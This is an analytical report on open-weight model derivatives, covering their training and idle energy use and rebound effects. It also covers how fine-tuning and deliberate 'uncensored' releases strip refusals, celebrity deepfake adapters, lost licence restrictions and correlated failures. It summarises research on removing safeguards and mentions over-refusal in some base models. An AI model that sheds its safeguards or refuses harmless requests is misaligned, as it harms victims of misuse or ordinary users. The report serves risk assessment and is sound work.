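The earlier estimate of about 32,000 derivatives covers all generations of Llama. To divide them into a realistic mix, the table uses the proportions from Unsloth's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B* page, which hosts a copy of one Llama model and lists 290 adapters, 281 fine-tunes, 25 merges and 39 quantized versions. The table uses the worked example's four hours for each adapter, the 500-hour maximum for each fine-tune and an assumed one hour for each merge or quantized version.

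| Kind of derivative | Number | GPU-hours each | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 14,600 | 4 | 58,000 |
| Full fine-tunes | 14,200 | 500 | 7,100,000 |
| Merges and quantized versions | 3,200 | 1 | 3,200 |
| All | 32,000 | | about 7,160,000 |

The 32,000 derivatives come from many base models, so it would be wrong to compare this total with Llama 3's 7.7 million GPU-hours alone. Meta reports that Llama 3.1 took another 39.3 million. The derivatives' total is about 15% of the two generations' combined GPU-hours, and including the training of other generations would lower the share further. Using the counts from the hub's table for Meta, which has a larger proportion of fine-tunes, raises the share to a little over a fifth.

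Even 15% is probably too high. Unsloth offers free notebooks that fine-tune a model on a borrowed GPU, and many entries listed as fine-tunes may come from short runs of this kind. If the average fine-tune takes 50 GPU-hours, the share drops to 1.6%. The 50 is a guess, and most of the records needed to improve on it don't exist. Raza and colleagues checked the pages of five derivatives and found that none gave GPU-hours, energy or emissions, whereas four of five base models gave GPU-hours.

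The same method gives a rough total for Qwen, the largest family on the hub. Qwen has 170,000 derivatives, of which 21% are fine-tunes and 70% are adapters. If every fine-tune took the maximum, the total would be about 18 million GPU-hours. On 400-watt chips, that would use about 8 gigawatt-hours and emit about 3,200 tonnes of CO2 on the grid in the worked example, less than a third of the emissions from training Llama 3.1.

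Small base models need fewer fine-tunes to reach half of their original training compute. Meta used only 1.46 million GPU-hours to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so 1,460 fine-tunes at the maximum of 500 GPU-hours each would use half as much. A popular small model could well have that many fine-tunes, but at 50 GPU-hours each it would need 14,600.

The total also depends heavily on a few derivatives that take a lot of computation. Some developers continue the original training on new text, and in the hand-checked sample described earlier, models made this way received 16% of downloads. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) in 7.0 million GPU-hours. If computing time rises in proportion to the amount of text, training on another 1% would take 70,000 GPU-hours, as much as 140 of the most compute-intensive fine-tunes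 in the table. Fifty-five such derivatives alone would bring the total to half of what training Llama 3 took, but nobody seems to have counted how many exist.

An assessor should therefore try to get the actual hours for the most heavily trained derivatives and can use rough averages for the adapters. Popularity is a poor guide to what to include, because unpopular models and failed runs that nobody uploaded used as much electricity in training as popular models did.

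### What it costs to keep a model running

A 400-watt GPU running at full power for a year uses about 3,850 kWh, including the same 10% overhead, which is as much as 2,190 of the four-hour fine-tunes. If all 32,000 Llama derivatives were four-hour fine-tunes, making them would take about 56,000 kWh, or what fifteen of these GPUs use in a year. For most model families, then, energy use probably depends much more on the number of copies running than on the number of derivatives.

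Few chips run at full power all year, so an assessor also needs to know how much energy an idle chip uses. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) measured four kinds of data-centre GPU, first with no program using them and then with a program that held memory but did no work. The last column shows how many four-hour fine-tunes would use as much energy as a year in the second state, including the 10% overhead.

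| GPU | Idle, no program | Idle, program loaded | Fine-tunes per year of loaded idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 54 W | 80 W | 438 |
| L40S | 36 W | 103 W | 562 |
| H100 | 72 W | 122 W | 666 |
| B200 | 182 W | 234 W | 1,279 |

The size of the model makes almost no difference to idle power. As soon as a program connects to the GPU, the chip raises its clock speed and keeps it high even when there is no work. Filling the memory changes the power draw by less than one watt. Vadari confirmed this by loading a 7-billion-parameter model, which left the GPU's idle draw within 0.03 watts of its draw with an empty block of memory of similar size.

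Much of this waste is easy to avoid. Recent drivers for Nvidia's chips have a setting that keeps the clock low between requests. In Vadari's tests, it removed 95–100% of the extra draw. The first answer after a pause took about 0.15 seconds longer on an H100, and later answers were as fast as before. The operator can also unload the model. Loading a 70-billion-parameter model draws an estimated 300 watts for 45 seconds, or 13,500 joules, while keeping it loaded on an H100 draws 50 extra watts. Unloading therefore saves energy if the next request is more than four and a half minutes away.

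The idle power attributable to a deployment depends on what would happen to the chip without it. The deployment accounts for all 122 watts that an idle H100 draws if the owner would otherwise switch the machine off, but only for the 50 watts it adds if the machine would stay on anyway.

Idle time also varies widely between operators. Vadari monitored 14 working H100s for 18 days and found that they were busy 0.11% of the time on average. Vadari also reports that Lei and colleagues found that idling during jobs accounted for 10.7% of the energy on a cluster of 756 GPUs. Neither group of GPUs is a sample of open-weight deployments, so it would be unwise to apply either figure to a whole model family.

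*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates that an H100 server idles at 2 to 3 kilowatts once its processors, fans and network equipment are included, and that a server in use 30% of the time spends about 70% of its energy on no useful work. The second estimate treats the share of time spent idle as the share of energy wasted. With the paper's own figures of 5,600 watts when busy and 2,500 when idle, the wasted share is about half. The paper's energy per question also needs correcting, from 37 watt-hours to about 16 for the server and from 19 to about 8 for a Mac Studio desktop computer. The desktop still uses about half as much energy per question, but only because the calculation assumes the server handles one question at a time.

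Home computers draw much less power. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured a consumer GPU drawing 12 to 26 watts when idle and an average of 63 to 130 watts while generating answers, depending on the model. Idling at 26 watts for a year uses 228 kWh, about as much as 130 of the fine-tunes.

The energy per answer depends mostly on how busy the machine is. In one of Vadari's tests, a single H100 generated a 128-token answer in 0.53 seconds, which at the chip's rated maximum of 700 watts takes at most 0.10 watt-hours. In another, the same model on the same kind of chip handled 64 requests at once and produced 9,287 tokens a second. At that rate, 128 tokens take at most 0.003 watt-hours, a thirty-ninth as much. A hundred people each running their own lightly used copy may therefore use far more electricity than if they shared one busy server. This is a disadvantage of spreading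 deployments out, though some users will have good reasons to do so, such as keeping medical records on their own premises.

### Whether efficiency reduces the total

More efficient methods reduce the energy each fine-tune or answer takes, but they can also lead people to run more fine-tunes and request more answers. Economists call this the rebound effect and express it as the percentage of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. If an improvement should cut energy use by 10% but extra use reduces the cut to 7%, the rebound is 30%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total energy use rises. Economists call this backfire or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal.

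The size of the rebound depends on how strongly people respond to price. Call the price elasticity ε, so that a 1% fall in price raises use by about ε%. If the price falls in line with the energy per answer, and the energy per answer falls to a fraction r of its old level, total energy becomes

r^(1 − ε) times what it was.

If the energy per answer halves and ε is 0.5, use rises by 41% and total energy falls by 29% instead of 50%, so the rebound cancels about 41% of the expected saving. If ε is 1.5, use almost triples and total energy rises by 41%. The paradox requires ε to be above 1. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives elastic demand as a condition for any direct rebound, but a partial rebound needs only some response to price.

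In the earlier deployer example, people responded the same way when the private cost c fell. But greater efficiency also lowers e, because each copy uses less energy.

Raza and colleagues believe that a rebound is under way. They cite the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres' electricity use will grow from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, though they concede that nobody has firmly established the cause. Growth alone is weak evidence, because people also use models more when the models get better. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives a more direct example from Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains. The company attributed this to new uses that the gains had encouraged. Longpre and colleagues found that the open models people downloaded in 2025 had on average 17 times as many parameters as those downloaded in 2020, while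 the use of quantization had risen fivefold. People seem to have used some of the savings from quantization to run bigger models.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate short-run price elasticities of demand just above 1 and conclude that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 1.1, halving the energy per answer would raise total energy use by 7%. But they compared companies that serve the same open-weight model at different prices, so part of the response is customers switching supplier, which doesn't increase total use. The short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably well below 1. It could be higher over several years, since firms need time to build cheap models into their products.

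OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI cut the prices of two of its models for less than three weeks in summer 2026, daily use of one rose 5.6-fold and of the other 13.8-fold, but most of the market share they gained came from other companies' models. *State of AI* (2026), a larger study of usage on OpenRouter, reports that demand was inelastic overall, with some signs of the Jevons paradox among very cheap models.

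According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality fell. The paper could not establish how much of the increase was due to price, and its estimates of that effect are some positive and others negative. Agents also took on harder tasks as they improved.

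The usual evidence against a full rebound comes from data centres in general. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) says that their workload grew by 340% while their energy use grew by only 20–70%, so energy use per unit of work fell by 61–73%. Without any efficiency gains, the same growth in workload would have more than quadrupled energy use. But computing would also have been more expensive, so the workload might have grown much less. The figures therefore can't rule out a full rebound, or even a backfire.

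Studies of whole economies mostly find a partial rebound. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes one simulation with a rebound of 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, and an estimate of 87% for Spain. By analogy, efficiency gains in AI probably still save some energy, but an assessor shouldn't count the full engineering saving. A cautious assessor could try rebounds of 30%, 60% and 100% and see whether the conclusion changes.

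For a model family, a rebound in running models is a much bigger concern than a rebound in making them. Hugging Face reports that the number of public models on its site nearly doubled in 2025. But even if cheaper methods led people to make ten times as many Llama derivatives, the resulting 320,000 four-hour fine-tunes would use only as much electricity as running 146 of the 400-watt chips for a year.

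### The pretraining that sharing saves

Sharing a model also saves energy when someone uses it instead of training their own from scratch. In the Llama 3.1 model card, Meta says that because it is releasing the model openly, the energy use and emissions of training "will not be incurred by others".

Releasing the model could save a large amount of computing. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took as many GPU-hours as 365,000 of the four-hour fine-tunes. If the release led just one organisation to drop plans for a similar model, the saving would exceed the lower estimate for making all 32,000 Llama derivatives, about 770,000 GPU-hours. Five such cases would offset the higher estimate.

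But Meta's statement holds only if others would have trained such a model without the release. A student who fine-tunes Llama on a borrowed GPU would never have used 1.46 million GPU-hours to train a model. Without Llama, the student would have used another open model, paid for a closed one or done something else. Companies that can afford to train large models often do so anyway. DeepSeek, for example, used 2.79 million GPU-hours to train V3 in the same year that Meta released Llama 3.1. The right credit is the number of training runs that people cancelled or never began because of the release, multiplied by the footprint of each. Nobody has published a count, so an assessor should give a range that starts at zero. If several base models were available, the assessor should also divide the credit for each cancelled run among them.

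For a release to reduce total energy use, the saving must also exceed any extra use the release causes. Avoiding one training run of the 8-billion-parameter model saves about 1 gigawatt-hour, as much as 265 of the 400-watt chips use in a year at full power. If the release leads people to run more than 265 additional chips at full power for a year, total energy use rises. Chips that would otherwise have run a closed model don't count as additional. The additional chips are presumably useful to their owners, so higher energy use doesn't by itself make the release a mistake.

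Some derivatives also save energy after release. If quantizing a model takes one GPU-hour and lets an operator serve it from one chip instead of two, the energy saved offsets the energy spent on quantizing within about an hour of use. An assessor who counts only the energy used to make derivatives will miss this saving, which may be one of the larger ones in a model family whose quantized versions people use heavily.

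## How safeguards and use restrictions get lost from copy to copy

A derivative can harm others by answering requests that its base model would have refused. Developers usually train a chat model to refuse requests such as those for help with fraud or malware, and many also attach a licence that forbids such uses. Either protection can be lost as people copy and modify the model. Someone who fine-tunes it on harmless data can weaken its refusals without noticing, someone else can remove them on purpose, and an uploader can leave the licence terms off the page. An assessor should measure these losses separately because accidental loss matters most to ordinary users, deliberate removal to the victims of misuse, and missing licence terms to companies and hubs that are trying to follow the rules.

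### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of harmless questions and answers, and found that both models then gave more harmful responses on average.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a similar experiment on newer models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the same two collections, without any safety-related questions, and repeated each run five times with different random numbers to see how much the results varied by chance. They then sent the models 440 harmful requests and had another language model judge how many each fulfilled. The share fulfilled rose substantially in every case. But one version of Llama fulfilled from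 73% to 82% of the requests after training runs that differed only in their random numbers, so a difference of a few percentage points between two derivatives means little if each was tested only once.

The new material in the fine-tuning data seems to cause most of the damage to safeguards. Llama fulfilled far fewer harmful requests after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own answers than after they fine-tuned it on human-written answers to the same questions.

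Fraser and colleagues describe both base models as instruction-tuned, but they link to the versions that Meta and Mistral published before instruction tuning. If they tested those versions, part of the rise may come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than losing their tendency to refuse.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published. They compared eight models with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and four with Qwen3-1.7B. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it resisted harmful requests. On average, the Llama group scored 4.9 points lower than its reference model, and the Qwen group scored 0.7 points higher.

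The Llama average includes the version Meta published before instruction tuning, which isn't a derivative of the reference model. Without that version, the average loss falls to 3.1 points, and one model accounts for about two-thirds of the remaining total. Excluding the version also lowers the average loss on a separate set of tests for help with cyberattacks, from 4.8 points to 0.6.

The Qwen result is only partly good news because all four derivatives refused harmless requests more often than their base model, by 20 points on average. One of them, a model for calling software functions, resisted harmful requests 18 points better but did almost 30 points worse on harmless ones. An assessor who tested only harmful requests would count it as an improvement. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't describe the hub as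 a whole.

Results for medical models are mixed too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety improved consistently in the UltraMedical models but got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) warn that fine-tuned models sometimes respond to harmful requests with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. They add that switching to another benchmark or judge can change the conclusion.

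Ordinary fine-tuning therefore often weakens refusals, but nobody can tell by how much from a model's description. To find out for a popular derivative, an assessor has to test it, preferably more than once and with both harmless and harmful requests.

### After several rounds

Many derivatives are made from other derivatives, so the loss of safeguards might build up. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned two models on three harmless tasks in a row, in all six possible orders, and measured how many requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, each model complied with.

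| | Before fine-tuning | Average after three rounds | Range across the six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |

The loss varies from round to round and depends on the order of training. In one order, Llama's rate rose from 5.8% to 28.7%, then 30.4%, then 52.1%, with little change in the middle round. Training on question answering brought the rate to only 10.4% when it came first, but the orders that ended with it finished at 47.7% on average. An assessor therefore can't estimate the total loss by multiplying one round's loss by the number of generations.

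The models' behavior before further fine-tuning also matters. Llama-3-8B complied with few harmful requests at that stage, but it also refused 72.4% of a difficult set of harmless ones, so some of what fine-tuning removes may be excessive caution. Mistral complied with more than half of the harmful requests even before further fine-tuning.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) notes that the existing defences it reviews all address a single round of fine-tuning. How much this matters depends on how many lineages contain several rounds. Longpre and colleagues found that about 7% of downloads go to models two or more derivations deep. For many of these models, the last step is probably quantization, which involves no new training material. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which very coarse quantization, to 2 bits, left models more vulnerable than quantization to 4 or 8 bits.

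### Safeguards removed on purpose

Some people publish derivatives specifically because these versions don't refuse requests. Developers have no reliable way to prevent this. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protective training can at best make them harder to remove. Users can also switch off any filter that runs outside the model.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, and 8,164 quantized or converted copies, or 2.4 per original. The count covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and most published only one. After a tool that automates removing safeguards came out in November 2025, new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

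Far fewer people do most of the repackaging, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. Closing those accounts might not cut off much of the supply. One has already disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its 936 uploads persist elsewhere, though it doesn't count them. Another has published more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so closing it would also affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

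In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a larger count, 11,598 models, averaging 15,461 downloads each. They started from models and datasets known to lack safeguards and trained a program to infer which related models lacked them too. But this method also picks up models that never had safeguards. Seven original releases by the company Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of all downloads. Without those seven, the average drops to about 9,200, and most models are well below it.

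Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models. The models they had classed as lacking safeguards answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for the others. Two language models acting as judges rated the first group's answers at about 4.2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.9 or less for the others. Repackaging made little difference, as compressed models answered 68% of the requests and the models they came from answered 72%.

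It is less clear what people do with these models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend them, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. A language model classified the applications in a single pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. Lin and colleagues list medical advice among the "malicious functionalities" of the models they found. But a nurse who wants a direct answer about overdoses, or a security tester whose questions look like an attacker's, may have a good reason to use a model that doesn't refuse. An assessor should count that benefit and not assume that every download has a criminal purpose.

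### People who never used the model

The best-documented harm to outsiders comes from image models. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai, a hub for image models, that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Nearly all of the models were meant to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. In a closer study of two model families on Civitai and Hugging Face, Hawkins and colleagues found 2,083 models made to depict identifiable people, and 96% of these models depicted women.

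Some of the women depicted aren't famous. More than 1,100 of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted somebody with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the model pages they examined.

Most of these models are adapters that add a person's likeness rather than remove a safeguard, but they raise the same problem. A company that runs a closed image model can refuse to load such an adapter or block the pictures it produces. Nobody else can do this when someone runs an open model on their own computer.

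The figures don't measure how many people were harmed. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but creators have a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, and couldn't count the images other people made. They cite a survey in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake, but those images may have come from any kind of tool. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

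Hubs can block some such models when they try. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models intended for child abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for generating realistic pictures of children. Hugging Face forbids content that depicts people without their consent, but it hosted almost 200 of the deepfake models in the study. These results cover only public hubs, and people also exchange models privately.

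### Why one unsafe copy is enough

Someone who chooses a derivative because it writes good Finnish gets, in effect, average safety, whereas a malicious user looks for the least safe derivative. In Han and Takahashi's Llama group, the derivatives scored 3.1 points below the reference model on average, but the worst scored 14.2 points below. Once such a model is public, it can reach any number of users, as Tse and colleagues point out. Making a thousand other derivatives safer would help ordinary users but would not stop a malicious user from downloading the least safe one.

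Suppose 5,000 people could each publish a copy of a model without its safeguards, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.3%.

This calculation assumes that the people decide independently, which they probably don't, because they use the same tools, read the same forums and run into the same technical obstacles. If they formed 50 groups of 100 whose members always did the same thing, the chance of at least one copy would be only about 5%. Or suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is too difficult for any of them to modify, and otherwise each has a 0.2% chance of publishing a copy. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one copy falls to about 50%. Differences in skill or motivation, however, make a copy slightly more likely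 if the average stays the same and people still decide independently.

The calculation hardly matters for small, popular models, because people have already published thousands of such copies. It is more useful for a very large new model. Fewer people have the hardware and skill to modify one, and those who try are less likely to succeed. Better protection can lower their chance of success further, but it has to be very good. In the example with 5,000 independent people, making each person ten times less likely to publish a copy still leaves a 39% chance that at least one copy appears. Each person would have to be a hundred times less likely to publish one to bring that chance below 5%.

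### What a copy adds to what was already available

The marginal risk of an unsafe copy is the harm that occurs with it minus the harm that would have occurred anyway. If 100 scammers use a new copy and 90 would otherwise have run their scams with an older model, the copy adds the harm done by the other ten, plus any extra harm it helps the 90 do. The alternatives to a new copy include earlier unsafe copies, models that never had safeguards, and ordinary models, which answered 23% of the harmful requests in Lin and colleagues' test.

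In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) made an early argument that cheaper fine-tuning helps attackers more than defenders on balance. It lowers an attacker's costs, so some people who would not have attempted an attack find it worthwhile. It also helps the people who detect and prevent attacks, which raises the attacker's costs again. Their main example, a small group planning a chemical attack, was hypothetical, and they thought the models of 2023 were not yet useful for it. They also named benefits of cheap fine-tuning, such as safety research and adapting models to minority languages.

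The number of unsafe copies seems to matter less than how easily people can use them. According to 10a Labs, new applications built on these models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to 140–188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new originals and coincided with the growth of Ollama, which lets people install a model with a single command. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that another original adds little if nobody makes it easy to run.

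For some harms, existing models are a poor substitute for a new one. One model that writes scam messages can replace another, but a model that depicts an actress doesn't help someone who wants pictures of a classmate. The first model made to depict the classmate may therefore do her serious harm, even though 34,000 similar models already exist. Better base models also seem to make a difference, even though people used photo-editing software for such pictures long before image models existed. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released its image model Flux.

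A copy also adds less risk if its base model never learned the dangerous material. Casper and colleagues report that leaving whole scientific fields, such as topics relevant to biological weapons, out of the training data can protect more durably than training a model to refuse. The method doesn't protect as durably against general tendencies such as toxicity, and it is still unclear whether it can limit skills that attackers and defenders share, such as hacking.

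If assessors judge each release only against what is already available, ten releases in a row might each look harmless because each is only slightly more useful to attackers than the last, even though together they make a large difference. Assessors can guard against this by also comparing each release with what was available at a fixed earlier date.

### Licence terms that nobody repeats

The loss of licence terms is harder to notice. Longpre and colleagues found that licences with acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses, have been replacing licences that allow any use, so a growing share of downloads comes with restrictions. But fine-tuning a model carries over its abilities and not its licence text, so the restrictions stay visible only if each uploader states them again.

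Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens. They collected the records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between parent and child models from tags, model pages and names. About 94% of the extracted links were correct when checked against a language model's reading of 417 records. A program searched the licences for restrictions on harmful uses. On a test set of 200 licences, it recognised 81 of the 89 that had such restrictions. They identified 1,916 base models with these restrictions, which had 133,812 descendants within ten derivation steps.

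The share of descendants that still show a restriction falls by half every 1.31 steps. After h steps, the fitted share is

0.5^(h / 1.31)

which gives 59% after one step, 20% after three and 2.5% after seven.

Xu and colleagues' best-known result is a "governance horizon" of seven steps, the first distance at which at least 80% of descendants lack enough public evidence to determine which restrictions apply. The 80% refers to descendants whose terms are unclear, so the other 20% don't necessarily still show a restriction. For example, a descendant with a complete record and a licence that permits everything has clear terms but no restriction. The researchers chose 80% as the cut-off; the measured share of descendants without enough evidence was 74% after six steps and 91% after seven.

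After one step, the order of the two measures reverses. The fitted share that still shows a restriction is 59%, but only 38% of descendants have enough evidence to determine their status. A model can repeat its parent's restriction but still have an unclear status if another ancestor has no known licence. The first measure also counts a descendant once for each restricted ancestor, while the second counts each descendant only once.

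The 38% is probably more important than the seven-step limit, because most downloads go to base models and their direct derivatives, and 62% of the direct derivatives in the audit already lack the evidence. The limit also depends on the cut-off: it stays at seven steps if the researchers require evidence for only 10% of descendants, but drops to six if they require 30% and to one if they require 40%. These findings show only that people can't work out the terms from public records, not that the terms stop applying in law.

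Merging adds a smaller problem. Uploaders gave permissive licences to 6.6% of merged models that had both restricted and unrestricted parents, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents with a known status were all restricted. The difference persists after statistical adjustment, but an age difference between the two groups may explain part of it.

To test whether such losses are typical of open sharing, Xu and colleagues also examined PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. They scored licences from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict and followed packages that build on strictly licensed ones. The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. They conclude that the collapse is specific to the way people derive open-weight models. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because software loses at least as much at the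 first step. The researchers also excluded packages without a recognisable licence but counted a missing licence as a loss for models.

### Three ways to restore the missing terms

Xu and colleagues also simulated three rules that a hub could use to fill in missing licences. Under the first, a model without a licence inherits the strictest one among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits a licence only if all its ancestors with known terms agree. Under the third, every model must have a declared status, and a model with no known terms anywhere in its ancestry counts as restricted by default. The table shows the average horizon, in steps, when the hub applies each rule to different shares of the missing licences.

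| Share of missing licences covered | Strictest ancestor | Only if ancestors agree | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 | over 30 |

Filling in only some of the missing licences achieves little because a single remaining gap can leave the terms of every later model in the lineage unclear. If seven models in a row lack a licence and the hub has a 75% chance of filling each gap, it will fill all seven only 13% of the time.

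Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage of mandatory declaration to orphan lineages, in which no ancestor has known terms for a model to inherit. But when the hub covers every missing licence, the inheritance rules also extend the horizon past 30 steps, so orphan lineages can't be blocking most descendants of restricted models. The average of 19.8 steps is also unreliable, because individual simulations ranged from 8 steps to more than 30 and the paper's point estimate is 9.

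The simulation also counts a model as repaired once it has a definite status, even if that status is wrong. Under mandatory declaration, if a student trained a small model from scratch and forgot to add a licence, the hub would list it as restricted. A hub could reduce such errors by asking uploaders first, or by using provenance tests to look for an unrecorded parent model and its terms. Even a correct record helps only with people who intend to comply. Lin and colleagues identified 98 open models without safeguards behind commercial web applications, and found that operators were using at least a quarter of them in breach of their licences.

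## How shared parts make deployments fail together

People remove safeguards or drop licence terms one copy at a time, but a flaw in the base model can reach every derivative at once. Deployments run by unconnected operators may then all fail in the same week. This is called correlated failure, and it happens because the deployments share a component. Correlation doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes days with very many failures more likely. An assessor who adds up the risk of each deployment separately will miss this.

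### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose N deployments each have a probability p of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is Np, whether or not the failures are related. The variance, which measures how far the number strays from that average, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between the failures of any two deployments, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The formula adds a variance of p(1 − p) for each of the N deployments and a covariance of rp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Pairs far outnumber deployments in a large family, so even a small r has a big effect on the total.

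If each of 1,000 deployments (N) has a 1% chance of failing on a given day (p = 0.01), we expect ten failures a day, whatever the correlation (r) between failures. If r = 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3, and nearly every day has fewer than 20 failures. If r = 0.1, the variance is 100.9 times as large, and the standard deviation is about 32. A shared flaw could produce this correlation by making about 109 deployments fail on 9.2% of days, with no failures on the other days.

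The wider spread matters only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If every failure costs 100 euros regardless of the others, the average loss is the same in both cases. But suppose repair staff can handle 30 deployments a day. They practically always keep up with independent failures, whereas correlated failures leave about 79 deployments unrepaired on each bad day. Patients also can't turn to a second hospital if its model has failed along with the first one's.

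Spreading the deployments over several families makes the number of failures less variable. If the 1,000 deployments belong to ten families of 100, with r = 0.1 within each family and no correlation between families, the standard deviation falls from 32 to about 10. Adding deployments to a single family doesn't have this effect. With a million deployments and r = 0.1, the standard deviation is still about three times the expected number of failures, compared with only 1% of it if failures were independent.

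### Do shared parts cause shared errors?

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to systems built from the same parts and tested whether such systems fail the same people. Its measure is the observed rate at which every system fails a person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For two deployments that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation r, this ratio is 1 + r(1 − p)/p. With p = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the ratio is 10.9, so a person is about eleven times as likely to suffer both failures as they would be if the failures were independent.

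Bommasani and colleagues first varied the training data. Using German loan records and US census data, they trained models for two or three related prediction tasks, either on the same people or on separate samples of equal size. Error rates were nearly identical under the two approaches, but the models trained on shared data generally failed the same people more often.

Sharing a base model gave mixed results. When models predicted whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace, those trained from scratch failed the same people more often than those built on CLIP, a general image model. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept its derivatives from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. In the language tests, which compared groups rather than individuals, a method that left 99.92% of the base model's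 parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap in failures as full fine-tuning. The proportion of weights that two derivatives share therefore seems to be a poor guide to r.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a base architecture raised this agreement by 7.6 percentage points and coming from the same company raised it by 6.6, with other features held constant. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

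These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake on questions both get wrong, not how often both get a question wrong, so they are not values of r. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. But models can have the same architecture without sharing weights, so the 7.6 points may understate the effect of a common base model.

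Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Part of this gap is legitimate, because an unqualified applicant should rank low on every list.

Switching to a different model family may therefore add less independence than the ten-family example suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, so the comparison is loose.

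### Flaws that derivatives inherit

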